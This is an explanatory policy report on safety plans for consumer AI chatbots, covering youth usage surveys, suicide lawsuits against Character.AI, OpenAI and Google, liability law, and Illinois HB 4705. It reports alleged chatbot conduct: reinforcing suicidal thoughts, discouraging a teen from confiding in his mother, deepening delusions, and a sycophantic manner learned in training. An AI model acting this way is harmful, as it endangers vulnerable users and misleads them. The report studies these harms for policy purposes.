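# Safety plans for widely used AI chatbots: user safety and mental health

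## What consumer chatbots are and who uses them for support

A safety plan for an AI chatbot is a company's written account of how it assesses, reduces and monitors the risks to the chatbot's users, and how it responds when something goes wrong. The main risks are suicide, self-harm and damage to mental health. Some laws and bills would make companies write, publish and follow such a plan, which some bills call a child protection plan. Lawmakers distinguish between chatbot providers and frontier developers. A chatbot provider offers a conversational AI product to the public, whether or not it trained the underlying AI, and is responsible for the safety plan. A frontier developer trains the most powerful AI systems, using more than a set amount of computing power, and the laws for frontier developers deal mostly with catastrophes such as mass death from a single incident. A company can be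 both. OpenAI, for example, trains some of the most powerful systems in the world and also runs ChatGPT.

Consumer chatbots are programs that converse in ordinary language with anyone who opens an app or web page. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022, is the best known. Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Meta AI are similar, while Character.AI became known for conversations with invented characters.

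### The model and the product

Each of these chatbots runs on a large language model, a system trained to predict text. During training, the model predicts what comes next in passages from a very large body of writing, and software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make later predictions slightly better. The developer then trains it further on examples and ratings of good replies so that it answers questions. When someone uses the chatbot, the model computes how likely each possible next fragment of text is, given the conversation so far. Software picks a fragment, adds it to the end and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. The model itself normally keeps no record of the exchange.

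Most other features a user encounters are part of the product built around the model. The provider places instructions, usually invisible to the user, before the user's first message. A persona can be just one of these instructions, telling the model to write as a loyal friend or a film character. To provide memory, software stores notes on earlier chats and inserts them into the text the model receives, so a reply can mention last week's quarrel even though the model has retained nothing. Filters are separate programs that check incoming and outgoing messages, and they can block a reply or add a crisis line number. Notifications bring people back to the app, and age settings determine what an account can do.

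Testing a chatbot's model alone can miss much of what users get, because the product's memory and instructions also affect the replies. Suppose a user types, late at night, that they have not slept again. Given only that message, the model might offer tips about caffeine. If the product's memory adds that the user recently lost a job and has stopped seeing friends, that context would justify a quite different reply. If the model is instructed to play a devoted romantic partner, it might invite the user to stay up and talk.

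The boundary is not always clear, because a company that trains its own model can train it to behave a certain way instead of asking for that behavior in the instructions. For example, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) cites leaked documents according to which Meta was training its chatbots to start conversations unprompted, so that people would return to the app and keep using it. The advocacy group, which wants chatbot companies to owe minors a legal duty of care, also links many of the harms it fears to memory and to personification, meaning design that makes a chatbot seem like a person.

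The company that runs a chatbot may not have trained the model behind it. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, Disney opened the bidding for a licence to Character.AI's technology at $20 million and is hiring much of its staff. If Disney wins the licence and launches a chatbot on Character.AI's existing model, Disney will be the chatbot provider and will choose the personas, filters and age settings for a model it did not train.

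### General-purpose, companion and mental health chatbots

General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, are meant for any task, from fixing a spreadsheet to planning dinner. Companion chatbots are designed for, or can sustain, an ongoing humanlike relationship with the user as a friend, partner or fictional character. Mental health chatbots offer something closer to counselling. Bills about them typically aim to stop AI from providing therapy without a licensed professional's oversight.

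Legislators use roughly these categories, but they have not agreed on where the edges lie. As the 2026 state sessions got under way, Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 US states and three federal proposals. About half of the year's bills dealt with companion chatbots specifically. The forum, a privacy think tank, identified three influential ways of defining one:

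- California's SB 243 turns on capability: can the system simulate a social relationship with the user?
- New York's S-3008C turns on behaviour, for example whether the chatbot retains information about the user between sessions or starts emotional conversations.
- The proposed federal GUARD Act turns on intent, so what counts is whether the company designed or marketed the product for companionship.

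These tests could easily give different answers for a general-purpose chatbot with a good memory and a warm manner. A definition based on intent would probably exclude a homework and coding assistant because it isn't marketed as a romantic partner. A definition based on capability might well include it, and the Future of Privacy Forum points out that such wording can also cover tutoring tools and wellness apps. Many bills exempt customer service systems, research assistants and workplace software, but often leave unclear what happens when an exempt tool moves into general conversation. A product can therefore be a covered chatbot, meaning one that falls within a given law, in one state but not in another.

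People do not keep to these categories. Someone who opens ChatGPT for help with an essay may mention, a few messages later, that they have stopped eating properly and are missing classes. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) describes a similar situation, in which a user gradually shows signs of distress during an ordinary task. It also cites a late 2025 survey of 2,000 UK adults for the charity Mental Health UK. Two thirds of those who had used AI chatbots to support their mental health had used a general-purpose one, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Meta AI, rather than a dedicated mental health app. A law that covered only products sold as companions or therapists would therefore miss a large share of the conversations it was meant to cover.

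### How many people use chatbots, and for what

In September 2026, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in a passage of its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) about opening ChatGPT to outside developers. This "collective" total may include people who use only the company's other products, so the figure for ChatGPT alone could be somewhat lower.

ChatGPT is also far ahead among teenagers. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 between 25 September and 9 October 2025. Gizmodo's *64% of Teens Say They Use AI Chatbots* reports that 59% said they used ChatGPT, 23% Gemini and 20% Meta AI. Nearly a third said they used chatbots at least daily, according to Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*.

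Most of this use is unrelated to distress. The most detailed recent source on American children is *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit concerned with children and technology. The polling firm SSRS surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 for it from 18 to 26 March 2026. It found that 67% use chatbots and 86% use AI of some kind, which includes search summaries, image generators and writing aids. The survey asked those who used any AI how often they used it for each of a list of purposes, and the most common were fun (89%) and schoolwork (85%).

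"Discussing your feelings or personal problems" was on the same list, and 37% of the AI users had done it at least once, or roughly 32% of all the children in the survey. The share rose with age, from 29% of AI users aged 9 to 12 to 48% of those aged 16 and 17. Most did it only occasionally, with 13% doing it weekly or more often. When the interviewers asked all the children whom they would turn to first about their feelings, 56% chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and only 5% a chatbot. But among children who rated their happiness at six or below out of ten, 16% would have turned to a chatbot first, and a safety plan has to take this smaller group into account.

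Common Sense Media also asked the children who had discussed their feelings with AI whether a chatbot had ever given them information about where to find mental health support. Overall, 39% said yes, compared with 48% of those who were often or sometimes lonely. The overall figure is hard to interpret because many of the conversations may have been about things like a falling-out at school, where a referral would be odd.

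Age rules do not keep younger children out. The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13, yet nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds, including 36% of 9-year-olds, have used a chatbot or companion, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). The figures come from a separate survey of 1,211 children that the institute, part of Common Sense Media, reported in October. The same survey suggests that young people's attachment to AI may be limited, since only 11% of the teenagers who used AI said they enjoyed it "a lot", and 4% of the young people named ChatGPT as the one platform they couldn't live without.

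### Why the figures for support differ so much

The widest international figures come from a survey by Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, which covered 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between 28 May and 21 August 2026. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reported in November that 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. The article also describes the 33% as having "an AI companion", but a person can use ChatGPT for company now and then without having a companion app or a steady relationship with a character. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, though the survey cannot show which came first.

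About 20% of the young people in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom used AI daily, compared with almost 40% in Brazil. Nearly half of the Australians with AI friends called the relationship high quality, compared with 12% of those in Poland.

According to the FingerLakes1.com article *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026), Gallup used nonprobability online samples in 14 of the 16 countries, so respondents there were not a random draw from the population. Gallup drew probability samples and interviewed people face to face in the other two. The Pinterest Impact Fund supported the work. At least some of the overall results are medians across countries, so 33% is not necessarily a third of all the young people in those countries.

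Researchers find lower rates of use when they ask narrower questions. In November 2025 they asked 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 about using chatbots for mental health advice, particularly when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed (Psychiatric News, *One in Five Adolescents Uses Chatbots for Mental Health Advice*). AJMC's *AI Chatbot Use for Mental Health Advice Rises Sharply Among US Youth* (2026) reports that a weighted 19.2% had done so, or about 8.2 million people, up from 13.1% in 2024. Of these users, 42.8% sought advice at least monthly, which would be about 8% of everyone aged 12 to 21.

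By comparison, the Jed Foundation, a suicide prevention charity, found that nearly three in five students used AI when they felt sad, stressed or lonely. *JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence* covers more than 5,500 students, a larger sample than the 1,009 above, but all of them attended schools enrolled in the foundation's own programs. I think the wording of any such survey matters more than its size.

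A student who plays a word game with a chatbot while sad is not asking it for mental health advice.

The best recent figures for adults are British. In the Mental Health UK survey, 37% of the 2,000 adults reported using an AI chatbot, regularly or occasionally, for help with their mental health or wellbeing. Peart and colleagues cite a second survey of 2,028 people, matched to the UK census, in which 33% reported using AI assistants for emotional support, companionship or social conversation. The two questions overlap but are not identical, and the similar results offer some reassurance that the true share is around a third.

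American figures for adults are harder to compare. Elon University surveyed 1,000 people from 18 to 22 May 2026 for the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), but all of them already used AI for social, emotional or personal purposes, so the survey cannot show how common such use is among adults in general. More than a third said their chatbot agreed with them too much. The university calls all these people "AI companion users", whatever product they use, so the label is much broader than the legal category of companion chatbot. Under that broad definition, 66% of people who use AI daily are companion users, according to a chart in Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’*.

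In the Mental Health UK survey, 41% of those who used chatbots for their mental health cited ease of access as a reason, 24% cited long waits for other support, and 24% cited discomfort about discussing mental health with friends or family. Peart and colleagues also point to the shortage of care. In England, only 47.7% of people aged 16 to 74 with symptoms of a common condition such as anxiety or depression reported receiving medication or psychological therapy. In the United States, 157 million people live in areas with an official shortage of mental health professionals.

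## The deaths and lawsuits that prompted legislation

US lawmakers took up chatbot safety after a small number of deaths, several of which became public because parents found the conversations and sued. The complaint in a lawsuit gives the family's account, and the company then responds. Chat logs are stronger evidence, although the lawyers on each side choose which passages to quote. The Character.AI cases that have ended were settled before a jury weighed the evidence.

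### The cases against Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, together with its two founders and Google, where both had worked. Garcia alleged that a humanlike and emotionally manipulative chatbot drew Sewell into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*).

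The published logs show how hard it is to judge such conversations one message at a time. Sewell talked for months with a character based on *Game of Thrones*. In one exchange that The New York Times published, he mentioned suicide and the character replied that it would not let him hurt himself. In the last exchange, which Garcia's lawyers reproduced, he wrote about coming home to the character, and it encouraged him to. A filter for words about suicide would probably have found nothing in that final exchange, though it might have alarmed someone who had read the earlier ones.

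Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado, died in November 2023, before Sewell, but her parents did not sue until September 2025. They alleged that she repeatedly told a Character.AI character she was thinking of suicide, and that the app neither directed her to help nor alerted anyone. Families filed three complaints within two days, including theirs, over a suicide, a suicide attempt and other harms. Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025) quotes a lawyer's allegation that the programmers designed the product "in a manner that would abuse and molest children". No court has found this claim about design and intent to be true.

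Some of the families were suing over a child who had survived. One parent told the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) that their son had become paranoid, had daily panic attacks, harmed himself and lost 20 pounds. His parents learned of the chatbot only by searching his phone. Adam Raine's father and Garcia testified at the same hearing, on 16 September 2025, so Congress heard about these cases long before any could come to trial.

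Character Technologies contested Garcia's suit but also changed its product. It added pop-ups that direct users to mental health resources, and in late 2025 it stopped users under 18 from having back-and-forth conversations with its characters, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). Younger users could still create one-off stories and videos. The changes don't prove that the old design caused a death, since a company facing lawsuits and regulators has good reason to make them whether or not it did.

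In January 2026, Kentucky became the first state to bring a chatbot harm case when it sued Character Technologies for allegedly preying on children and leading them to self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026).

### The cases against OpenAI and Google

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. That August, his parents brought the first wrongful death suit against OpenAI over ChatGPT, and they have since campaigned for new legislation. CBS News' *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death* reports their allegation that the chatbot guided him to the decision to end his life. The case took the issue beyond companion apps, because Adam had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork.

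Both sides rely on the chat logs. The Raines' lawyers wrote that OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that the company never ended the conversation or alerted anyone. They also alleged that ChatGPT's replies discouraged Adam from confiding in his mother. OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit. The company wrote that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its safeguards.

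Both counts can be accurate, because software can detect danger hundreds of times and insert a crisis line number a hundred times while the conversation continues much as before. The parties dispute whether that was a reasonable response to what OpenAI's systems had detected, and whether a better one would have saved him.

Seven more suits followed on 6 November 2025, four of them over deaths. Six of the seven users were adults, and the oldest of those who died was 48. The three survivors alleged that ChatGPT had reinforced delusions or caused breakdowns. Others sued in 2026, including a Canadian mother whose daughter had died, as Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* reports.

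The largest wave of lawsuits came in October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted 13 complaints in two days: eight from state attorneys general, four from individuals in San Francisco and a proposed class action over children's data. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents many of the plaintiffs, announced that one of the San Francisco suits concerns the death of a 15-year-old. The organisation had already filed about a dozen complaints against OpenAI in California with other lawyers, and it was part of the Raines' legal team. Many of these cases are now part of a single coordinated proceeding, which the organisation expects the October suits to join. Their claims are still undecided.

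In the state suits, by contrast, the main charge is that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. The examples include suicide, delusions and dangerous medical advice, as well as poor tax advice and the collection of children's data. An attorney general who sues over deception generally has to show that the company misled consumers, and can often win without proving that a chatbot caused any particular death. Florida had already sued over similar concerns in June.

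Google faces a suit over its own chatbot as well. Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in October 2025 after about two months of using Gemini. His father sued Google in a California federal court in March 2026, alleging that Gemini played a sentient AI wife, sent his son on imaginary missions and presented death as a way for the two to be together. Google responded that Gemini had made clear it was an AI and had referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline many times. Federal cases of this kind usually take years to reach trial, so for now the two accounts remain in dispute.

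### Product, speech and Section 230

On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando refused to dismiss most of Garcia's case, in the first substantial ruling on these questions. A judge at that stage assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true, so Conway decided which claims the law would allow and did not decide whether Character.AI had harmed Sewell.

One question before Conway was whether a chatbot is a product. American law generally makes the seller of a defective product liable for injuries even if the seller was not careless, but courts have been reluctant to extend that rule to words and ideas. In 1991, a federal appeals court declined to apply it to the publisher of a mushroom guide after two readers relied on the book and became critically ill. Conway treated Character.AI as a product where Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, such as the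 lack of age checks, but not where they arose from the ideas or expressions in the conversations.

Design is easy to distinguish from content in an age check, but much harder to distinguish in a chatbot's reply. If a company instructs a model to play a devoted partner, the devotion is both a design decision and the content of every message the user reads. Garcia's case settled before Conway had to separate the two.

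Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the suit. Its lawyers argued that courts protect films and video games, including violent ones, and that users have a right to receive speech whoever or whatever produces it. Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights, but wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She thought the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. She left the question open for later in the case.

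The ruling did not address Section 230 because the company had not based its motion on it. This federal law prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, which is why a person defamed in a social media post usually cannot sue the platform. The law does not protect a service for content it helped to create or develop. Because the provider's system generates a chatbot's replies, the protection is a poor fit for them. A provider could respond that the model draws on other people's writing and that the user's prompts, or a character another user designed, shaped the result. I expect that argument to be more likely to succeed for a quoted web page than for months of intimate role-play.

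In July 2026 Google failed to win dismissal of the activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit over false statements in its AI's output, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The case shows that a company may have to defend its AI's words in court, but defamation has its own rules and doesn't require a court to decide why someone died. Conway's ruling does not bind other judges, and the settlement means no appeals court will review it.

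### Causation when a user was already unwell

To win a negligence claim, a family must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure was a cause of the death, though not necessarily the only one. In many states, the failure need only be a substantial factor. But courts have traditionally treated suicide as a separate act, so that whoever committed an earlier wrong is not liable for the death. There are exceptions where, for instance, the defendant could foresee the suicide and had a duty to prevent it.

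Many of the users in these cases were ill or suicidal before they used the chatbot. One man with bipolar disorder alleges that he shared intense delusions with ChatGPT, and that it deepened them and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). OpenAI could argue that his illness would have led to the same crisis anyway. His lawyers can reply that a defendant is liable for the harm it causes even if the injured person was unusually vulnerable, and that making an existing illness worse is still an injury.

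An earlier illness can also help the plaintiff, because if the user told the chatbot about it, the provider will find it harder to argue that the danger was unforeseeable. The 377 flagged messages are so important in the Raine case for the same reason. They are evidence of what OpenAI's systems had detected, even if no employee read them.

Foreseeability is also central to a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

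### The settlements and the bankruptcy

In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed in principle to settle five cases, including Garcia's. The terms are secret, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings. The injuries included the suicides of two teenagers, according to Law360's *P.J. v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. The teenagers were presumably Sewell and Juliana. The court dismissed Garcia's case in October 2026. Other families continued to sue, and as of June no court had found a defendant liable in the remaining cases, according to Levine's *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* (2026).

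Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It told the court that high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", had contributed to its shortage of cash (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware*, 2026). Its costs alone seem enough to explain the shortage. From January to August 2026 the company spent $56.1 million on computing, or about $7 million a month, while its total revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million in a month. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) likewise reports that the business was unsustainable even without its legal problems. The bankruptcy therefore does not prove that lawsuits can close a chatbot company.

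The bankruptcy filing automatically halts most private lawsuits against the company, though not usually those against other defendants such as Google. Claimants then seek a share of whatever money is left, and those without collateral are paid only after secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy. State regulators can generally continue cases that protect the public, but they can't simply collect penalties.

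The company is also selling its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the court approves, a buyer will generally be responsible only for the liabilities it agrees to take on, and injured users will have to seek compensation from the sale proceeds. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the platform and Disney as the winner of the $20 million licence. The platform bid includes $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The cash and the licence total $44.7 million, but the company owes more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Unless it has substantial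 other assets, some creditors will not be paid in full.

The court must still approve the sale and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December. Attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia have intervened. They first gave notice that any sale would have to deal with "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). In November they asked the judge to exclude certain sensitive data, and the models trained on it, from the sale. The company has promised not to transfer the accounts or data of users under 18. Jones objects that deleting a child's chats does not remove what a model learned from them, and adds that nobody has established whether Sewell's chats are in the training data.

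### What a lawsuit can show about how common a harm is

A lawsuit can establish in detail how one conversation went wrong. It can also force a company to hand over internal records that outsiders would not otherwise see, such as test results, staff warnings and the number of messages its software flagged. Those records might include the company's estimates of how many users are at risk. A settlement usually ends that process before the public learns much.

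The number of lawsuits is a poor guide to the number of people harmed. A family can sue only if it knows about the conversations, can obtain them and finds a lawyer, and lawyers prefer cases with striking logs and a defendant that can pay. Many harms may therefore never become known. But some of the deaths in the complaints might have happened without a chatbot. About nine people in 100,000 die by suicide each year worldwide, so one would expect roughly 90,000 suicides a year among a billion chatbot users even if chatbots had no effect. Some of those people will have talked to a chatbot about how they felt, and their logs will be painful to read whether or not the chatbot contributed to their deaths. Studies that compare users with similar people who don't use chatbots are needed to find out whether chatbots raise or lower the number of suicides.

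## Why chatbot providers are regulated separately from frontier developers

Lawsuits come after an injury, but lawmakers can require companies to plan ahead. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require this of frontier developers, but those laws are poorly suited to the chatbot cases. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires a published safety framework only from frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the archived text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Character.AI's revenue was far below that. Even for the companies it covers, SB 53 has no category for chatbots or for harm to a child.

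Some legislators have therefore tried to add a second set of rules for chatbot providers. An Illinois bill, HB 4705, includes both sets.

### The two definitions in HB 4705

Representative Daniel Didech filed the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* in the Illinois General Assembly on 29 January 2026. As introduced, the bill would require two kinds of company to write, publish and follow a plan.

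| | Large frontier developer | Large chatbot provider |
|---|---|---|
| What the company does | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Makes a covered chatbot available in Illinois |
| Minimum annual revenue, including affiliates | $500 million | $25 million |
| Minimum number of users | None | 1 million a month |
| Risk the plan must address | Catastrophic risk | Child safety risk |
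| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $50,000 |

Operations are the calculations a computer performs during training, and 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros. A covered chatbot is a service that lets ordinary people talk with a general AI model, has at least a million monthly users, and is foreseeably likely to attract minors.

Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. SB 53 defines the term in almost the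 same words.

A child safety risk is much smaller in scale. It is the risk that a chatbot, in conversation with a minor, behaves in a way that would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, bodily injury (including through self-harm) or severe emotional distress if a human did it. An injury to one minor is enough for a child safety incident, which the provider would have to report to the attorney general within 15 days. The plan would have to cover the risk of severe distress without physical injury, but the provider would not have to report such a case.

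The maximum fines differ, but each is 0.2% of the minimum revenue for that kind of company. The $50,000 maximum for chatbot providers would have little effect on a laboratory with billions in revenue. However, the higher maximum applies to any large frontier developer that violates the act, so the attorney general could argue that it also covers a laboratory's failures as a chatbot provider.

### How the bill would classify four companies

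Four invented companies show where the lines fall:

- Alder is a laboratory that trains models above the computing threshold. It has $4 billion in revenue and runs a chatbot with 50 million monthly users, many of them teenagers. It is both a large frontier developer and a large chatbot provider, and its plan must address both risks.
- Birch runs a companion app on a model it rents from another firm. With 3 million monthly users, including teenagers, and $40 million in revenue, it is a large chatbot provider only.
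- Cedar trains models as large as Alder's and earns $900 million a year by selling access to them. It has no chatbot of its own, so it is a large frontier developer only. Birch is one of its customers.
- Dogwood runs a companion app with 200,000 monthly users. It is neither, whatever its revenue.

Birch might train Cedar's model a little further to give it a warmer manner. That probably would not make Birch a frontier developer, because the bill counts the computing power the company itself used.

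The two thresholds also differ in how easily a company can tell whether it has crossed them. From 2027 the California Department of Technology must report each year on whether SB 53's definitions need updating, and its criteria include whether a company can know its status before it trains a model and whether outsiders can verify that status. Developers plan training runs in advance, so they can usually tell beforehand whether they will cross a computing threshold. A threshold based on users is harder to predict and verify, because a chatbot can gain a million users in a few weeks and usually only the provider knows the exact number. HB 4705 also does not specify whether the million users must live in Illinois or what happens if the number falls below a million for a month.

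### A gap in the definition of child safety risk

HB 4705 names chatbot providers as a separate class of company, but its definition of child safety risk covers only "a frontier developer's foundation model" in a covered chatbot "operated by the frontier developer". Alder's chatbot fits that definition, but Birch's app does not, because Birch is not a frontier developer and Cedar, which trained the model, does not operate the app. Read literally, the bill would require Birch to publish a plan for a risk that, under the bill's definition, its app cannot pose. Birch would also have no incidents to report, since an incident must result from a child safety risk.

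The same would be true of Disney if it launched a chatbot on Character.AI's technology and attracted a million users. Character.AI probably never trained a model above the computing threshold, so the bill might not have covered the company whose chatbot prompted the first lawsuits.

The gap probably comes from wording that Illinois shares with a Utah bill, HB 286. The 28 January version of that bill, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), contains a nearly identical definition. That definition makes sense in Utah's bill because only a large frontier developer that runs a covered chatbot has to write a child protection plan. The Illinois drafters seem to have added a second class of company without adjusting the definition. A passage that applies to both classes refers only to how "the large frontier developer" decides that a model has changed, which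 appears to be another leftover.

A court might read the definition broadly, because legislators would not create a class of company with no duties, but a company facing a fine would argue for the literal reading. Legislators could close the gap by defining the risk to include any foundation model in a covered chatbot, whoever trained it.

### The argument for separate rules

A plan for catastrophic risk can ignore one user's death because it is far below the threshold of more than 50 people in a single incident. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in a year, the total would exceed 50, but each death would be a separate incident. In none of them would the model have helped to build a weapon or attacked a computer network, and where encouraging suicide is a crime, it is usually a different crime from murder or assault.

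In a narrow exception, both SB 53 and HB 4705 treat a loss of control over a frontier model that causes even one death as a critical safety incident, which the developer must report. But a chatbot that stays in character while a user describes suicidal thoughts is probably working much as its provider configured it, so it would be hard to call this a loss of control.

Legislators could instead lower the catastrophic threshold to a single death. In California, reports about individual teenagers would then go to the Office of Emergency Services, an agency set up to deal with disasters. Birch would still be outside the law because it has not trained a large model.

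The second premise is that harm to users depends more on the design of the product than on the computing power behind the model. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represents many of the families, attributes the harms to "specific design choices" that make chatbots humanlike, compliant and flattering. Google, a defendant in some of the cases, does not accept that account of its own products. But Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) agrees that chatbots raise consumer safety issues distinct from the national security issues of frontier models, and that the two need different rules. Google also considers computing power alone a poor measure even of frontier risk, both too broad and too narrow, though it would accept 10^26 operations as a stopgap threshold.

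Character.AI is good evidence that the risk a chatbot poses to its users doesn't depend only on the computing power used to train it. Its characters held some teenagers' attention for months, and a persona, a memory and notifications need very little computing power compared with training a frontier model. Computing power still matters, because a more capable model may be better at noticing that a user is in danger and also better at persuading them of something false. A regulator can't tell from the number of training operations alone which effect will be larger.

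HB 4705 does not follow this premise consistently. It would require a provider to publish summaries of its risk assessments when it puts a new or substantially modified model into its chatbot, but not when it keeps the same model and adds long-term memory or a romantic persona, even though those changes could matter more to a lonely 14-year-old than a model upgrade.

Third, the provider sees the conversations. Birch knows how old its users claim to be, how long they have been talking and what they wrote last week. If Cedar hosts the model, its servers process the same text, but the requests come from Birch, and Cedar may not know which user wrote them. If Birch runs a downloaded model on its own computers, the developer does not see the conversations.

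Rules based on what a provider knows, or ought to know, could lead it to watch people more closely. *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 316* (2026), from the industry group NetChoice, argues that a companion chatbot bill rewards "more invasive data collection" because it can hold a company responsible for knowledge it should have had. This is a real drawback, particularly if providers respond by demanding identity documents. But some providers already scan messages for signs of self-harm, as the 377 flagged messages in the Raine case suggest. For them, a safety plan would mostly concern what happens after the software detects those signs.

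Finally, the provider can change the app directly and respond to individual users. Character.AI ended open-ended conversations for under-18s without needing a new model. Most of Google's own proposals for minors are similar changes, such as persistent disclaimers, a ban on gamified rewards, and pausing a conversation about self-harm to show crisis resources. A developer such as Cedar can write conditions into Birch's contract or cut off the whole app, but it usually can't phone a parent or change one user's settings.

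Small providers may lack the staff to do this well. That is a reason to exempt providers below a revenue threshold, but a weak reason to make the developer responsible instead.

A more fundamental objection is that separate rules can become weaker. Gondwe (2026), in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, argues that Google's division treats frontier dangers as exceptional and everyday harms as familiar enough for existing law. This makes harms that build up gradually, through dependency and repeated small decisions, less visible. HB 4705 gives this objection some support. It would forbid large frontier developers to deploy a model that poses an unreasonable catastrophic risk and would require them to have an outside audit every year, but chatbot providers would have neither obligation. Legislators could require audits of both kinds of company and still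 keep the rules separate, so Gondwe's argument is a stronger objection to weak chatbot rules than to separate ones.

### Harms that begin in training

The case for separate rules is weakest where the harm comes from the model itself. For example, a model can learn sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, in training, because people who rate replies often prefer the ones that agree with them. Models can also be trained to start conversations unprompted, as Meta reportedly did with its chatbots.

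This makes little difference for Alder, which both trains the model and runs the chatbot, but it matters a great deal for Birch, which uses Cedar's model. Birch can instruct the model to disagree more and filter out some of the worst replies, but it can't undo Cedar's training. A law that regulates only the provider therefore puts the duty on the company with less control over the cause.

But Birch chooses its supplier. It can test the model before using it, and HB 4705 would require it to publish a summary of the results. If several apps found that Cedar's model encouraged delusions, Cedar would have a commercial reason to retrain it. That pressure depends on Birch testing competently and finding a better model it can afford, and neither is certain.

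A law could address this more directly by requiring Cedar to give its customers the results of its tests for sycophancy and responses to self-harm. SB 53 comes close in one respect by requiring frontier developers to publish each new model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use, but the risk assessments it requires cover only catastrophes. The four premises support giving the provider the main duty, but they don't show that the developer should have none.

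### Small apps and adult users

HB 4705 would not protect Dogwood's 200,000 users. Its threshold spares small companies the expense of outside assessments, and a plan from a company with a million users will usually protect more people. But total harm depends on the risk to each user as well as the number of users. People who seek out a small companion app may talk to it for hours a day, while many of a large chatbot's users want help with tasks such as spreadsheets.

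The Illinois attorney general would have little power to correct this. HB 4705 would allow the office to update the definition of a large chatbot provider so that it continues to apply to "well-resourced companies". But the bill does not list the definition of a covered chatbot, which contains the million-user minimum, among those the office may change. Legislators would probably have to amend the act to cover Dogwood.

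Lawmakers could require basic precautions from more companies and reserve the full plan for large ones. SB 316, a later Illinois bill, takes up the first part of this idea. It would prohibit companies from offering an AI companion without a protocol for detecting and addressing suicidal thoughts. The bill defines a companion by its simulated relationships and memory, not by computing power.
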